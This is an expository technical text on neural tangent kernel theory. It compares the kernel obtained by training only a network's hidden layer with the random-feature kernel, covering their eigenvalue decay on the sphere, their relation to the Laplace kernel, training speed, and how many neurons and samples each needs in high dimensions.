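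A model with a single weight illustrates the test. The model is f(w) = α(w² − 1), the weight starts at 1, and the target is 1. The initial output is 0, and the first and second derivatives at w = 1 both equal 2α, so the left side of the condition is 1/(2α). For α = 100, the left side is 0.005, the exact solution is w = 1.00499, and the linearised model gives 1.005. For α = 1, the left side is 0.5, the exact solution is 1.414, and the linearised model gives 1.5. Multiplying the output by a large factor therefore makes the model lazy without changing its width.

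For a two-layer network with smooth neurons and a factor α(m) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound the average of this quantity by a multiple of 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)). The bound goes to zero when m·α(m) tends to infinity, which is the condition for lazy training given earlier. This condition fails when α(m) = 1/m. By power counting, each of the m neurons must then move by order one for the output to change by order one. Movements of this size change many activation patterns, so the initial features no longer describe the network.

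A finite network can leave the lazy regime even with the 1/√m factor. In Du and colleagues' proof, the bound on how far the weights move grows with the number of examples and the initial error, and also grows as λ₀ shrinks. Two nearly identical inputs with different labels therefore make the linearisation less reliable, because the weights must move far to separate them.

The learning rate matters too, because a large step can move the weights out of the region where the linearisation holds. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists an infinitesimal learning rate among the theory's assumptions, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) states that the initialisation scale, learning rate and width together determine whether a network undergoes lazy training or feature learning.

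*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) shows that the lazy regime appears as √m·α grows, where α again multiplies the output. It also compares the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel before and after training. Outside the lazy regime, the kernel acquired a structure that depended on the dataset.

### The balance between the two terms

The full tangent kernel sums one product of derivatives for each trainable weight, so freezing a group of weights removes that group's terms. The full kernel is therefore the sum of the hidden-layer and last-layer kernels. The same rule applies when only the biases are trained, as in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* (2026). Zhao describes the full kernel as richer than a random-feature model's, although its features are equally fixed.

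The proportions depend on how the network is set up. If the output weights have mean square c² and the hidden layer learns s times as fast as the last layer, the kernel is

s c² uκ₀(u) + κ₁(u).

The factor c² comes from the aᵣ² in the hidden-layer term. Chizat and colleagues include it as the variance of the output weights, as does *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Doubling every hidden weight vector wᵣ quadruples the random-feature term but leaves the hidden-layer term unchanged, because the slope of a ReLU depends only on the sign of wᵣ·x.

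These choices change the predictions. The earlier example had one training input with label 1 and a new input at 60° to it. If the initial function is zero, training only the hidden layer gives a prediction of 0.33 for the new input, compared with 0.61 for training only the last layer. Training both layers with equal learning rates gives 0.55 for c = ½, 0.47 for c = 1 and 0.39 for c = 2. A comparison of "the NTK" with a random-feature model therefore depends on c and s, but a comparison of the hidden-layer and last-layer kernels does not, because constant factors cancel in kernel regression without regularisation.

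The last-layer term of the kernel can be far larger than the hidden-layer term in the parameterisation that practitioners normally use. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, compare this parameterisation with the one used in theory. The standard network has no factor of 1/√m in front of the sum and draws its output weights with variance 1/m instead. Both networks have the same distribution of functions at initialisation, but their gradients differ. In the standard network, the last-layer term grows in proportion to m while the hidden-layer term stays at order one. With a single learning rate that doesn't shrink with width, the last layer dominates. Its weights start at about 1/√m but receive updates of order one, so the kernel can't be expected to stay constant.

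Freezing the last layer of a two-layer network removes this difference. The hidden-layer gradients have the same distribution in both parameterisations, so the hidden-layer tangent kernel is the same.

### Zero output weights and the initial function

If the output weights are frozen at zero, the network can't train, because its output is zero for every choice of hidden weights, so their gradient is zero too. If the output weights start at zero but are trainable, they move by only about 1/√m. The hidden-layer term of the kernel contains their average square, which is then about 1/m, so a very wide network behaves like a random-feature model even though all its weights are trainable.

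The frozen output weights must therefore be nonzero, which generally makes the initial function f₀ nonzero. As with last-layer training, a single trained network's prediction is the average prediction plus the random term f₀(x) − kₓᵀK⁻¹f₀(X), but kₓ and K now contain values of the hidden-layer tangent kernel.

This randomness can be larger than the prediction itself. In the 60° example with c = 1, the hidden-layer prediction averages 0.33 over random initialisations, but single networks vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.84 (variance 0.71). As with full training, this spread differs from that of a Gaussian process posterior, because the covariance of f₀ is still the random-feature kernel.

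Changing the scale c of the frozen output weights does not solve the problem. The average prediction stays the same, because the factor c² cancels between kₓ and K⁻¹. The initial function grows in proportion to c, while the movement of the hidden weights needed to fit the labels shrinks as 1/c. A smaller c therefore reduces the randomness but makes the linearisation less accurate.

Removing the initial function directly is better. Chizat and colleagues do this by training f − f₀ in place of f, which sets the initial output to zero and leaves the gradients unchanged. Initialising the neurons in cancelling pairs also works, and leaves the limiting kernel unchanged because opposite output weights have the same square. Ju and colleagues define their model as the linearised change in the output, so f₀ does not appear in it.

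### Deeper networks

For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues compute the full tangent kernel one layer at a time. Let Σ⁽ᴸ⁾ be the random-feature kernel of a network with L layers of weights (with a superscript, Σ is a kernel and not a sum). Let Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁾ be the same expectation with the slopes σ′ in place of the activations σ. The recursion starts from Θ⁽¹⁾ = Σ⁽¹⁾, which is the inner product of the inputs up to scaling and a bias term, and continues with

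Θ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ + Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾.

The formula follows from the chain rule. A network with L + 1 layers of weights consists of a network with L layers, an activation function applied to each of its outputs, and one more layer of weights Wᵢ. The derivatives with respect to the last layer are the activations, and their inner product converges to Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾. The derivative with respect to a lower-layer weight is a sum over the neurons i of the last hidden layer, and each term has Wᵢ and the slope of the activation function at that neuron as factors. In the inner product of these derivatives for two inputs, the terms that link different neurons vanish in the limit. The remaining terms are an average of Wᵢ² times the neuron's slopes at the two inputs times Θ⁽ᴸ⁾, which converges to Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾.

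Freezing the last layer therefore removes Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ and leaves Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ · Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾. *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), which extends the theory to many more architectures, splits the kernel in the same way. Training the last layer adds the expected product of the last hidden layer's activations.

The random-feature kernels of the inner layers stay in the formula. Written out for three layers of weights, the full tangent kernel is

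Θ⁽³⁾ = Σ⁽¹⁾Σ̇⁽²⁾Σ̇⁽³⁾ + Σ⁽²⁾Σ̇⁽³⁾ + Σ⁽³⁾,

with one term for each layer of weights, from the lowest to the last. Freezing the last layer removes only Σ⁽³⁾. The term for the middle layer still contains Σ⁽²⁾, the random-feature kernel of a two-layer network, because the middle weights multiply the outputs of the first hidden layer, just as the last layer of a two-layer network does.

In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, the hidden-layer tangent kernel gives perpendicular inputs a similarity of 0. With three layers of weights and the √2 normalisation, the term for the lowest layer is still 0, but the term for the middle layer is κ₁(0) · κ₀(κ₁(0)) = 0.318 × 0.603 = 0.19. An input's similarity to itself is 2, since each of the two trainable layers contributes 1. Training on a single example therefore moves the prediction at a perpendicular input by about 10% of that example's label. Because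 each trained layer contributes equally to an input's similarity to itself, freezing the last of L layers removes 1/L of that similarity, which is half in a two-layer network and a tenth in a ten-layer one.

To fit arbitrary labels, the kernel must be positive definite, meaning that the Gram matrix of any distinct inputs has only positive eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues prove this on the unit sphere for networks with biases, at least two layers of weights and a non-polynomial activation. Their proof uses the last-layer term Σ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾, which freezing the last layer removes, and needs only that the product Θ⁽ᴸ⁾Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ has no negative eigenvalues. Two-layer networks with the last layer frozen therefore need a separate argument, such as Du and colleagues' result for inputs that are not parallel. With three or more layers of weights, the result of Jacot and colleagues still applies indirectly,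 because Θ⁽ᴸ⁾ is already positive definite and multiplying it by Σ̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ preserves this property, by a standard theorem on entrywise products of matrices.

All these formulas describe the limit in which every hidden layer is infinitely wide, and Jacot and colleagues take the widths to infinity one layer at a time. At finite width, training several hidden layers together is harder to control, which is partly why *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022) trains only the middle layer. If the bottom layer were also trained, the combined output of the first hidden layer could change enough to switch many neurons in the second on or off, and the linearisation would no longer hold. Training the middle layer alone keeps the term Σ⁽²⁾Σ̇⁽³⁾, which has no counterpart in the hidden-layer tangent kernel of a two-layer network.

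## Which functions each kernel contains and how fast it learns them

For inputs of length 1, the random-feature kernel and the hidden-layer tangent kernel depend only on u = x·x′, which stays the same when both inputs rotate together. Because of this symmetry, we can work out which functions each RKHS contains and how long gradient descent takes to learn them. The functions in both spaces are sums of spherical harmonics, which are waves on the sphere, but high-frequency harmonics have a much larger norm in the random-feature RKHS.

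### Spherical harmonics and eigenvalues

A Fourier series is a sum of sines and cosines that represents a function on a circle. Spherical harmonics replace the sines and cosines when the function is on a sphere in d dimensions. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k, restricted to the sphere, that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree. The harmonics of degree 0 are the constants, those of degree 1 are the linear functions, and those of degree 2 include x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂². There are 2k + 1 independent harmonics of degree k in three dimensions, and their number grows as k^(d−2) in d dimensions.

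Suppose x′ is uniformly distributed on the sphere and Y is a harmonic of degree k. For a kernel κ(x·x′), the average of κ(x·x′)Y(x′) over x′ is μₖY(x), so the kernel returns the same harmonic multiplied by a number. This number is the eigenvalue μₖ, and all harmonics of degree k share it. As Bietti and Bach explain, it equals

μₖ = c_d ∫ κ(u) Pₖ(u) (1 − u²)^((d−3)/2) du,

with the integral taken from −1 to 1. Here Pₖ is the Legendre polynomial of degree k in d dimensions, and c_d is a constant that depends only on d. For d = 3, c_d is ½ and the factor with the exponent disappears.

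The eigenvalues determine the RKHS norm. If f is a sum of harmonics, each with mean square 1 and its own coefficient a, the squared norm of f is the sum of a²/μₖ over all the harmonics. A harmonic with eigenvalue 0.01 therefore has norm 10, and one with eigenvalue 0 is not in the RKHS. When μₖ falls quickly with k, the coefficients of f must fall quickly too, which makes f smooth. If the ratio of two kernels' eigenvalues stays between two positive constants, their RKHSs contain the same functions, although the norms can differ.

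The table gives the eigenvalues for d = 3, with the √(2/m) normalisation and output weights of mean square 1.

| Degree k | Number of harmonics | Random-feature kernel κ₁ | Hidden-layer tangent kernel uκ₀ | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0234 | 0.0547 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 9 | 0.000651 | 0.00456 | 7 |
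| 8 | 17 | 0.0000229 | 0.000557 | 24 |

For either kernel, the eigenvalues, counted once per harmonic, sum to κ(1) = 1. Harmonics above degree 2 account for less than 1% of this sum in the random-feature kernel and about 10% in the hidden-layer tangent kernel.

### The decay follows from the kernel's behaviour at its endpoints

A Fourier series converges slowly for a function with a jump or a kink and quickly for a smooth one. Bietti and Bach prove a similar result for kernels on the sphere. They consider a kernel that is smooth for u strictly between −1 and 1 and, for small positive t, has the expansions

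κ(1 − t) = polynomial + c₊t^ν + smaller terms,

κ(−1 + t) = polynomial + c₋t^ν + smaller terms,

where ν is positive and not an integer. Under a mild condition on the derivatives, the eigenvalues for large k behave as

μₖ ≈ (c₊ + c₋) C k^(−d−2ν+1) for even k,

μₖ ≈ (c₊ − c₋) C k^(−d−2ν+1) for odd k,

where C depends only on d and ν. If the factor in brackets is zero, the eigenvalues of that parity decay faster. A kernel that is smooth at both endpoints has eigenvalues that decay faster than any power of k.

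The proof integrates by parts repeatedly. Each round contributes a factor of about 1/k², until the derivatives of κ become too singular at the endpoints to continue. To find the exact rate, Bietti and Bach subtract multiples of (1 − u²)^ν and u(1 − u²)^ν, which have the same singularities as κ and known eigenvalues. The remainder is smoother and contributes less at high frequencies.

For the random-feature kernel, the expansion near u = 1 is

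κ₁(1 − t) = 1 − t + (2√2/3π) t^(3/2) + …,

so ν = 3/2 and the eigenvalues decay as k^(−d−2). For the hidden-layer tangent kernel, the first non-integer term is −(√2/π)t^(1/2), which comes from the neurons whose activation boundary lies between two nearby inputs. This gives ν = 1/2 and a decay of k^(−d).

### One more derivative

The factor of k² between the two rates corresponds to one derivative, because differentiating a wave of frequency k multiplies its squared size by about k². A function therefore needs about d/2 square-integrable derivatives to have a finite norm under the hidden-layer tangent kernel, and d/2 + 1 under the random-feature kernel. Bietti and Mairal show that an even function, one with f(−x) = f(x), belongs to the RKHS of the full tangent kernel if its derivatives up to some order of at least d/2 exist and are bounded. The same holds for the random-feature kernel with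 d/2 + 1 in place of d/2. For d = 10, these minimum orders are five and six.

A ReLU neuron on the circle (d = 2) separates the two spaces. Its output max(cos θ, 0) has a kink, so its Fourier coefficients fall as 1/k² at even frequencies. Under the hidden-layer tangent kernel, the terms of its squared norm behave as k⁻⁴ · k² = k⁻² and have a finite sum. Under the random-feature kernel they behave as k⁻⁴ · k⁴ = 1, so the sum diverges. (For d of 3 or more, both norms are infinite.)

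An exact relation between the eigenvalues gives the same result. Bietti and Bach do not state it, but it follows from the properties of spherical harmonics that they list. Let ρₖ be the eigenvalues of the random-feature kernel and τₖ those of the hidden-layer tangent kernel. Then

τₖ = ρₖ (k(k + d − 2) + 1)/d.

This follows from treating a neuron's output σ(w·x) as a function of its weights w, with the input x fixed. The weights can be written as w = rs, where r is the length of w and s its direction. The output is then rσ(s·x), and r² has mean d, so the random-feature kernel is 2d times the average of σ(s·x)σ(s·x′) over directions s. The hidden-layer features are the gradients of this output with respect to w, which have two perpendicular parts. The part along s has length σ(s·x), and its inner products contribute ρₖ/d to the eigenvalue. The other part is the derivative of σ(s·x) as s moves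 over the sphere, and its inner products contribute k(k + d − 2) times as much. This factor comes from the Laplacian of the sphere, just as differentiating cos kθ twice gives a factor of k² on the circle.

The relation gives the ratios in the last column of the table, where the ratio for d = 3 is (k² + k + 1)/3. It also implies that the two kernels have zero eigenvalues at exactly the same degrees.

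### Smoothness against approximation

The extra derivative makes functions in the random-feature RKHS more stable. In any RKHS, a function of norm 1 can change between two inputs by at most the distance between their feature vectors. The random-feature vectors of two inputs are never further apart than the inputs themselves, so a function of norm 1 in the random-feature RKHS has a slope of at most 1.

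The full tangent kernel sets no such limit. For inputs of length 1 at a distance D from each other, Bietti and Mairal bound its feature distance by √D + 2D. At small distances, this limits the change in a function's value to a multiple of √D, which is a Hölder condition with exponent ½. For any two inputs, they construct a function of norm 1 that reaches the maximum change. With the hidden-layer tangent kernel, the average slope of this function between the two inputs is 2.3 when they are 8° apart and about 21 when they are 0.08° apart.

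The same authors compared kernels for networks with two convolutional layers on deformed images of handwritten digits. When only the last layer was trained, the feature distance between the original and deformed images grew roughly in proportion to the size of the deformation, for small deformations. When all layers were trained, the distance grew roughly as the square root of that size, so very small deformations had a relatively large effect.

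The full tangent kernel is less smooth than the random-feature kernel and better at approximating rough functions. Bietti and Mairal consider even functions with a bounded slope, which may have kinks that put them outside both kernels' function spaces. For each kernel, they bound the error of the best approximation that uses a function from its space with norm at most B. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound falls as B^(−1/(d/2−1)) for the full tangent kernel and B^(−1/(d/2)) for the random-feature kernel. In ten dimensions, halving the bound therefore requires a norm 16 times as large with the full tangent kernel and 32 times as large with the random-feature kernel.

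Neither a larger function space nor a smoother kernel is better for every task. Bietti and Mairal expect the larger space to help when data are plentiful, and smoother kernels to be safer when data are scarce.

### Freezing the last layer keeps the set of functions

Bietti and Mairal analyse the full tangent kernel uκ₀ + κ₁ and find that its decay k^(−d) comes from the hidden-layer term, while the last layer's contribution becomes negligible at high frequencies. This implies that freezing the last layer leaves the set of functions unchanged, a consequence the paper does not spell out. The full kernel has eigenvalues τₖ + ρₖ, and by the exact relation

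(τₖ + ρₖ)/τₖ = 1 + d/(k(k + d − 2) + 1)

at every degree where the eigenvalues are positive. This ratio is d + 1 for constants, 2 for linear functions, and closer to 1 at each higher degree. Because it always lies between 1 and d + 1, the two kernels contain the same functions, and their norms differ by a factor of at most √(d + 1).

The predictions can still differ because the minimum-norm interpolant depends on the exact norm. In the earlier 60° example, the predictions were 0.33 and 0.47.

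*Kolmogorov Width Decay and Poor Approximators in Machine Learning* (2020) states instead that the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel and the random-feature kernel decay at the same rate. E and Wojtowytsch assume that all output weights have the same size a₀ and all hidden weight vectors have length 1. They argue that the full tangent kernel lies between the random-feature kernel and (1 + a₀²) times that kernel, where one kernel is larger than another if subtracting the smaller from the larger leaves a valid kernel.

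The lower bound is correct because the hidden-layer term is itself a kernel, but the upper bound does not hold. The proof of the upper bound uses |v·w| as an upper limit on the length of the vector v = Σᵢ cᵢσ′(w·xᵢ)xᵢ. Since w has length 1, |v·w| is only the length of v's projection on w, which is never longer than v. The projection omits the part of the gradient along the sphere, and that part causes the slower decay.

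With the inequality reversed, the argument shows that the hidden-layer tangent kernel is at least a₀² times the random-feature kernel. For standard Gaussian hidden weights and output weights of ±1, the factor is 1/d. One RKHS contains another exactly when subtracting the second kernel from some multiple of the first leaves a kernel, a standard criterion that *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) also uses. The hidden-layer RKHS therefore contains the random-feature RKHS, so including the last layer adds no new functions. This argument doesn't require the inputs to lie on a sphere.

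E and Wojtowytsch also give a decay rate for the random-feature kernel that conflicts with the one above. On a sphere in d + 1 dimensions, they find that the eigenvalues fall as k^(−(d−3)/2). However, they start from a formula for the coefficients of the ReLU activation, which decay as k^(−(d+3)/2). The kernel's eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of these coefficients, so they decay as k^(−d−3). This agrees with Bietti and Mairal after accounting for the extra dimension.

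### The missing odd frequencies

The table has zeros at degree 3 for both kernels, and the same happens at every higher odd degree. The reason is that a ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even function:

max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2.

Any sum of neurons σ(w·x) is therefore a linear function plus an even one. The hidden-layer gradient features have the same form, because each is the slope, ½ + ½ sign(w·x), times the linear function x·Δw. The ½ gives a linear function, and the sign term gives a product of two odd functions, which is even.

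Neither model can therefore represent x₁x₂x₃, a harmonic of degree 3. Both can fit its values on a training set that has no parallel inputs, but the fitted function is wrong elsewhere. If the fitted function's linear part is zero, it predicts the same value at x and −x, although the correct values have opposite signs. Adding data or neurons does not fix this. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has the same restriction for any choice of weights, so lazy training is not the cause. The set of functions that Ju and colleagues prove learnable for the hidden-layer model is restricted in the same way.

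Biases can supply the missing odd degrees in both models, but in different ways. If each hidden neuron has a trained bias that starts at zero, the gradient with respect to that bias is aᵣσ′(wᵣ·x). This adds κ₀(u) to the hidden-layer tangent kernel, which becomes (u + 1)κ₀(u). The added term has positive eigenvalues at all odd degrees, and they also decay as k^(−d). *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (Geifman, Yadav and colleagues, 2020) proves that with such biases, all eigenvalues of the full tangent kernel are positive for networks with two or more layers of weights. In two-layer networks, this remains true when the last layer is frozen, because the added term comes from the hidden layer.

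In a random-feature model, biases that start at zero stay at zero and have no effect, so they need random initial values. With standard Gaussian biases, the kernel becomes 2κ₁((1 + u)/2), which is smooth at u = −1. By Bietti and Bach's theorem, the eigenvalues for even and odd degrees then both decay as k^(−d−2). As another remedy, Bietti and Bach suggest adding features that multiply each neuron's output by each coordinate of x, which gives the kernel (1 + u)κ₁(u).

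### Why depth changes so little

A second hidden layer also closes the gap. After the first hidden layer, two opposite inputs have similarity κ₁(−1) = 0 instead of −1, so they are no longer opposites when they enter the second layer.

For a random-feature model with three layers of weights, the kernel is κ₁(κ₁(u)). Near u = 1, κ₁(1 − t) ≈ 1 − t + bt^(3/2), where b = 2√2/(3π). Applying κ₁ again adds another bt^(3/2), so the full kernel has a t^(3/2) coefficient of 2b. Near u = −1, the inner kernel is κ₁(−1 + t) ≈ bt^(3/2). The outer kernel has slope ½ at zero, so the coefficient there is b/2. The theorem then gives eigenvalues proportional to 2b + b/2 at even degrees and 2b − b/2 at odd degrees, so at high frequencies the odd eigenvalues are about three fifths of the even ones.

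The exponent 3/2 stays the same because κ₁ is close to the identity near u = 1, so composing it with itself only adds to the coefficient. Bietti and Bach prove that this holds at any depth. With L layers of weights, the random-feature eigenvalues decay as k^(−d−2), with a constant that grows linearly in L. The full tangent kernel's eigenvalues decay as k^(−d), with a constant that grows as L². A deeper fully connected ReLU network therefore gives a kernel with the same functions as a shallow one, apart from the odd degrees that the shallow kernel lacks.

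Freezing the last layer changes neither these rates nor the leading constant. The term it removes from the full tangent kernel is the random-feature kernel of the whole network, which has no t^(1/2) term at either endpoint.

This stability is a property of ReLU. A step activation, which outputs 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, has the random-feature kernel κ₀. Each composition of κ₀ halves the exponent ν, from 1/2 to 1/4 and so on, so the kernels of deeper networks contain rougher functions. However, a step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train only the last layer.

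### The Laplace kernel

The hidden-layer tangent kernel has the same decay as the Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖) with c > 0. On the sphere, the distance between two inputs is √(2(1 − u)), so near u = 1 the Laplace kernel is approximately 1 − c√(2(1 − u)). This gives ν = 1/2 and a decay of k^(−d). The Laplace kernel is smooth at u = −1, so it has no parity gap.

Geifman and colleagues prove that on the sphere, the Laplace kernel and the full tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with biases have the same RKHS, and that for deeper networks the tangent kernel's RKHS contains the Laplace kernel's. Chen and Xu prove the reverse inclusion, so the two spaces are equal at any depth. They expand both kernels in powers of u and show that the tangent kernel's coefficients fall at least as fast as the Laplace kernel's, which decrease as n^(−3/2). A large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore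 has a larger coefficient than the tangent kernel at every power.

The tangent kernel and the Laplace kernel do not have the same RKHS when a two-layer network has no biases, because the Laplace RKHS contains functions of odd degree that the network cannot represent. With biases, the two spaces are equal, even if only the hidden layer is trained, since freezing the last layer does not change the eigenvalue decay. The random-feature kernel has a strictly smaller RKHS than the tangent kernel, but its RKHS is still larger than the Gaussian kernel's if it includes the missing odd-degree functions. The Gaussian kernel is smooth everywhere, so its RKHS contains only infinitely differentiable functions.

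Although the two kernels share a set of functions, Geifman and colleagues point out that their eigenvalues differ even after shifting and rescaling, so the kernels may behave slightly differently.

### From eigenvalues to training time

The eigenvalues also determine how quickly gradient descent learns each frequency. If the loss is mean squared error and enough training inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere, the error along harmonics of degree k shrinks roughly as exp(−μₖt), so the time to learn them is proportional to 1/μₖ. Gradient descent learns low frequencies first, a pattern known as spectral bias.

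For the full tangent kernel, Geifman and colleagues conclude that learning a harmonic of frequency k takes on the order of k^d steps. The eigenvalues of the hidden-layer tangent kernel decay at the same rate, so doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by about 2^d. For random features, the factor is 2^(d+2). In three dimensions, these factors are 8 and 32. They apply in the limit of high frequencies, but are already close to the exact values between degrees 4 and 8, which are 8.2 and 28.4 in the table.

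The time needed to reduce the error by a factor of e is 1/μₖ. For a harmonic of degree 8 in three dimensions, this is about 1,800 units of time for the hidden-layer tangent kernel and about 43,700 for the random-feature kernel. The random-feature kernel learns a constant faster, in 2.7 units compared with 8 for the hidden-layer tangent kernel. The learning rates and the scale of the output weights affect these absolute times, but not how the times grow with frequency.

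Freezing the last layer slows learning, by an amount that follows from the same numbers. When all layers train at the same rate, the full network's eigenvalues are the sums of the frozen-last-layer and random-feature kernels' eigenvalues. In three dimensions, the full network learns a constant four times as fast as the network with its last layer frozen, and a linear function twice as fast. At degree 8, it is only 4% faster.

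Bietti and Bach illustrate the effect of slow learning with kernel ridge regression on a sphere in four dimensions. The target function jumped from 0 outside a cap of the sphere to 1 inside it. When the regularisation could be as weak as needed, all the kernels they tested improved at a similar rate with more data. When they set a minimum on the regularisation, which has a similar effect to stopping gradient descent early, the tangent and Laplace kernels could do better than the random-feature kernel on large samples. The random-feature kernel can also approximate the jump, but it needs weaker regularisation or longer training.

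### Early training in high dimensions

The rates k^(−d) and k^(−d−2) apply when the frequency is large compared with the dimension. When d is large, training may reach only low degrees, where the two kernels' eigenvalues are much closer. By the exact relation, the hidden-layer eigenvalue for d = 100 is 2.0 times the random-feature eigenvalue at degree 2 and 4.1 times at degree 4. The largest difference is at degree 0, where the random-feature eigenvalue is 100 times the hidden-layer eigenvalue.

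When the input dimension d is large, both kernels have eigenvalues of order d^(−k) at each fixed degree k that they both contain. The exception is degree 0, where the hidden-layer tangent kernel's eigenvalue is of order 1/d. Linear functions therefore take time of order d to learn, and quadratic functions take time of order d². For a long period between these times, the network has learned little more than a linear function.

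Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks of finite width. The inputs need not lie on a sphere, but each must be a linear transformation of a vector whose coordinates are independent and rarely take extreme values. The neurons are initialized in pairs whose outputs cancel. When only the first layer is trained, the theorem requires the number of examples and the number of neurons each to be at least of order d^(1+α), for a constant α between 0 and ¼. This width is far smaller than the one in Du and colleagues' convergence proof, and the network may leave the lazy regime later in training.

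Under these conditions, the network stays close to a linear model trained with the same learning rate η for a number of steps of order (d log d)/η. The features of this model are

(1/√d)(ζx, ν),

where ζ is the average slope of the activation on a standard Gaussian input. The constant ν depends on the activation and on the covariance of the inputs. For ReLU and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, ζ = ½ and ν = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40. The kernel of this linear model matches the parts of the hidden-layer tangent kernel at degrees 0 and 1, to leading order in d.

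Hu and colleagues find that the simple model also needs the norm ‖x‖ as a feature when the second layer trains, alone or together with the first. A ReLU network without biases computes the length of the input times a function of its direction, so for inputs off the sphere the degree-0 component is a multiple of ‖x‖ instead of a constant. The norm is needed because the random-feature kernel's degree-0 eigenvalue lets it learn this component in a time that does not grow with d, while the hidden-layer tangent kernel needs a time of order d.

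## How many neurons and samples each model needs in high dimension

On a sphere in d dimensions, there are about d^k/k! independent spherical harmonics of degree k. For d = 100, there are 100 linear functions, 5,049 harmonics of degree 2, 171,600 of degree 3 and 4.4 million of degree 4. A model that can represent every function of a given degree needs at least as many trainable weights as there are harmonics of that degree, and at least as many training examples to determine those weights. When d is in the hundreds, these numbers limit both models long before the eigenvalue decay at high frequencies matters.

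Ghorbani and colleagues turned this counting argument into theorems about the two parts of a linearised two-layer network. When neurons are limited but data is not, training the hidden layer can fit polynomials one degree higher than training the last layer of an equally wide network. Both can fit the same degree when width is unlimited and only data is limited.

### The setting

The inputs are uniformly distributed on the sphere of radius √d, and the m hidden weight vectors are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. The number w·x then has variance 1 and is nearly Gaussian for large d. Apart from constant factors, the random-feature model is

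f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x),

and the hidden-layer tangent model, meaning the linearised network with only its hidden layer trained, is

f(x) = Σᵣ (bᵣ·x) σ′(wᵣ·x),

where the vector bᵣ is proportional to the weight change Δwᵣ.

The theorems describe what happens when d grows and the number of neurons or examples grows as a power of d. Classical statistics usually keeps d fixed, and its guarantees become very weak in high dimension. For functions with β derivatives, the classical error bound with n examples falls as n^(−2β/(2β+d)). With β = 2 and d = 100, halving this bound takes about 67 million times as many examples. Ghorbani and colleagues' results also give the error for each target function, whereas classical lower bounds concern the hardest function in a class.

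### Unlimited data and a limited number of neurons

Let R(ℓ) be the mean squared error of the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ. Suppose that m lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and is separated from both by at least a small power of d. With high probability over the random hidden weights, the smallest error that each model can achieve is then approximately

R(ℓ) for the random-feature model,

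R(ℓ+1) for the hidden-layer tangent model.

As d grows, the difference from these values shrinks to zero relative to the mean square of the target. Each model therefore fits the low-degree part of the target almost perfectly and almost none of the rest.

Each theorem gives a lower and an upper bound on the error, and the two bounds require different assumptions about the activation σ. These assumptions use the Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are orthogonal under the standard Gaussian distribution. The k-th Hermite coefficient of σ is the average of σ(z) times the degree-k polynomial when z is a standard Gaussian. Because w·x is nearly Gaussian, this coefficient measures how much of a neuron's output has degree k.

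For the random-feature model, the lower bound requires only that the output of the activation σ has a finite mean square. The upper bound also requires the Hermite coefficients of σ to be nonzero for every degree from 0 to ℓ. Some such condition is necessary because, for example, a sum of any number of quadratic neurons is always quadratic.

For the hidden-layer tangent model, the upper bound requires nonzero coefficients up to degree ℓ + 1. Both bounds require that σ′(z)² grow more slowly than exp(z²/2). The lower bound also requires two degrees k ≥ 2ℓ + 7 at which σ′ has nonzero coefficients and the ratio of the k-th coefficient of z²σ′(z) to that of σ′(z) takes different values. All commonly used activations, including ReLU, satisfy the conditions of the lower bound.

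### Why the width determines the degree

Counting weights explains why a model can't represent every polynomial of too high a degree, but not why it fails almost completely on any particular one. For random features, the proof of this failure uses the random directions of the neurons. The degree-k part of a neuron's output is spread over all B harmonics of that degree, so a fixed target of degree k matches, on average, only 1/B of that part's squared size.

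When m is much smaller than d^(ℓ+1), the parts of different neurons with degree above ℓ are almost orthogonal, so their small contributions don't reinforce one another enough to reproduce the target. Together, m neurons capture at most a fraction of about m/B of the target's mean square, where B is now the number of harmonics of degree ℓ + 1. This fraction goes to zero as d grows.

Any polynomial of degree at most ℓ is a weighted average of neurons over all possible directions, if the neurons have a nonzero component of every degree up to ℓ. Replacing this average with a weighted average of m random neurons gives a squared error of order d^ℓ/m, which is small once m is much larger than d^ℓ.

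The hidden-layer tangent model gains its extra degree from the factor bᵣ·x. For ReLU, the slope σ′ is a step from 0 to 1, and its best linear approximation is ½ + 0.40z. The product (b·x)σ′(w·x) therefore contains the term

0.40 (b·x)(w·x),

which is quadratic in x. Any quadratic form in d variables is a sum of at most d such products, and with d or more random directions wᵣ, the vectors bᵣ can be chosen to produce the right sum. The higher-degree parts of the step function add an error that shrinks as d/m, so m only has to be much larger than d. The random-feature model must instead build a quadratic form from the degree-2 parts of whole neurons, with one adjustable number for each, and needs many more than d²/2 neurons.

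### Comparing at equal numbers of trainable weights

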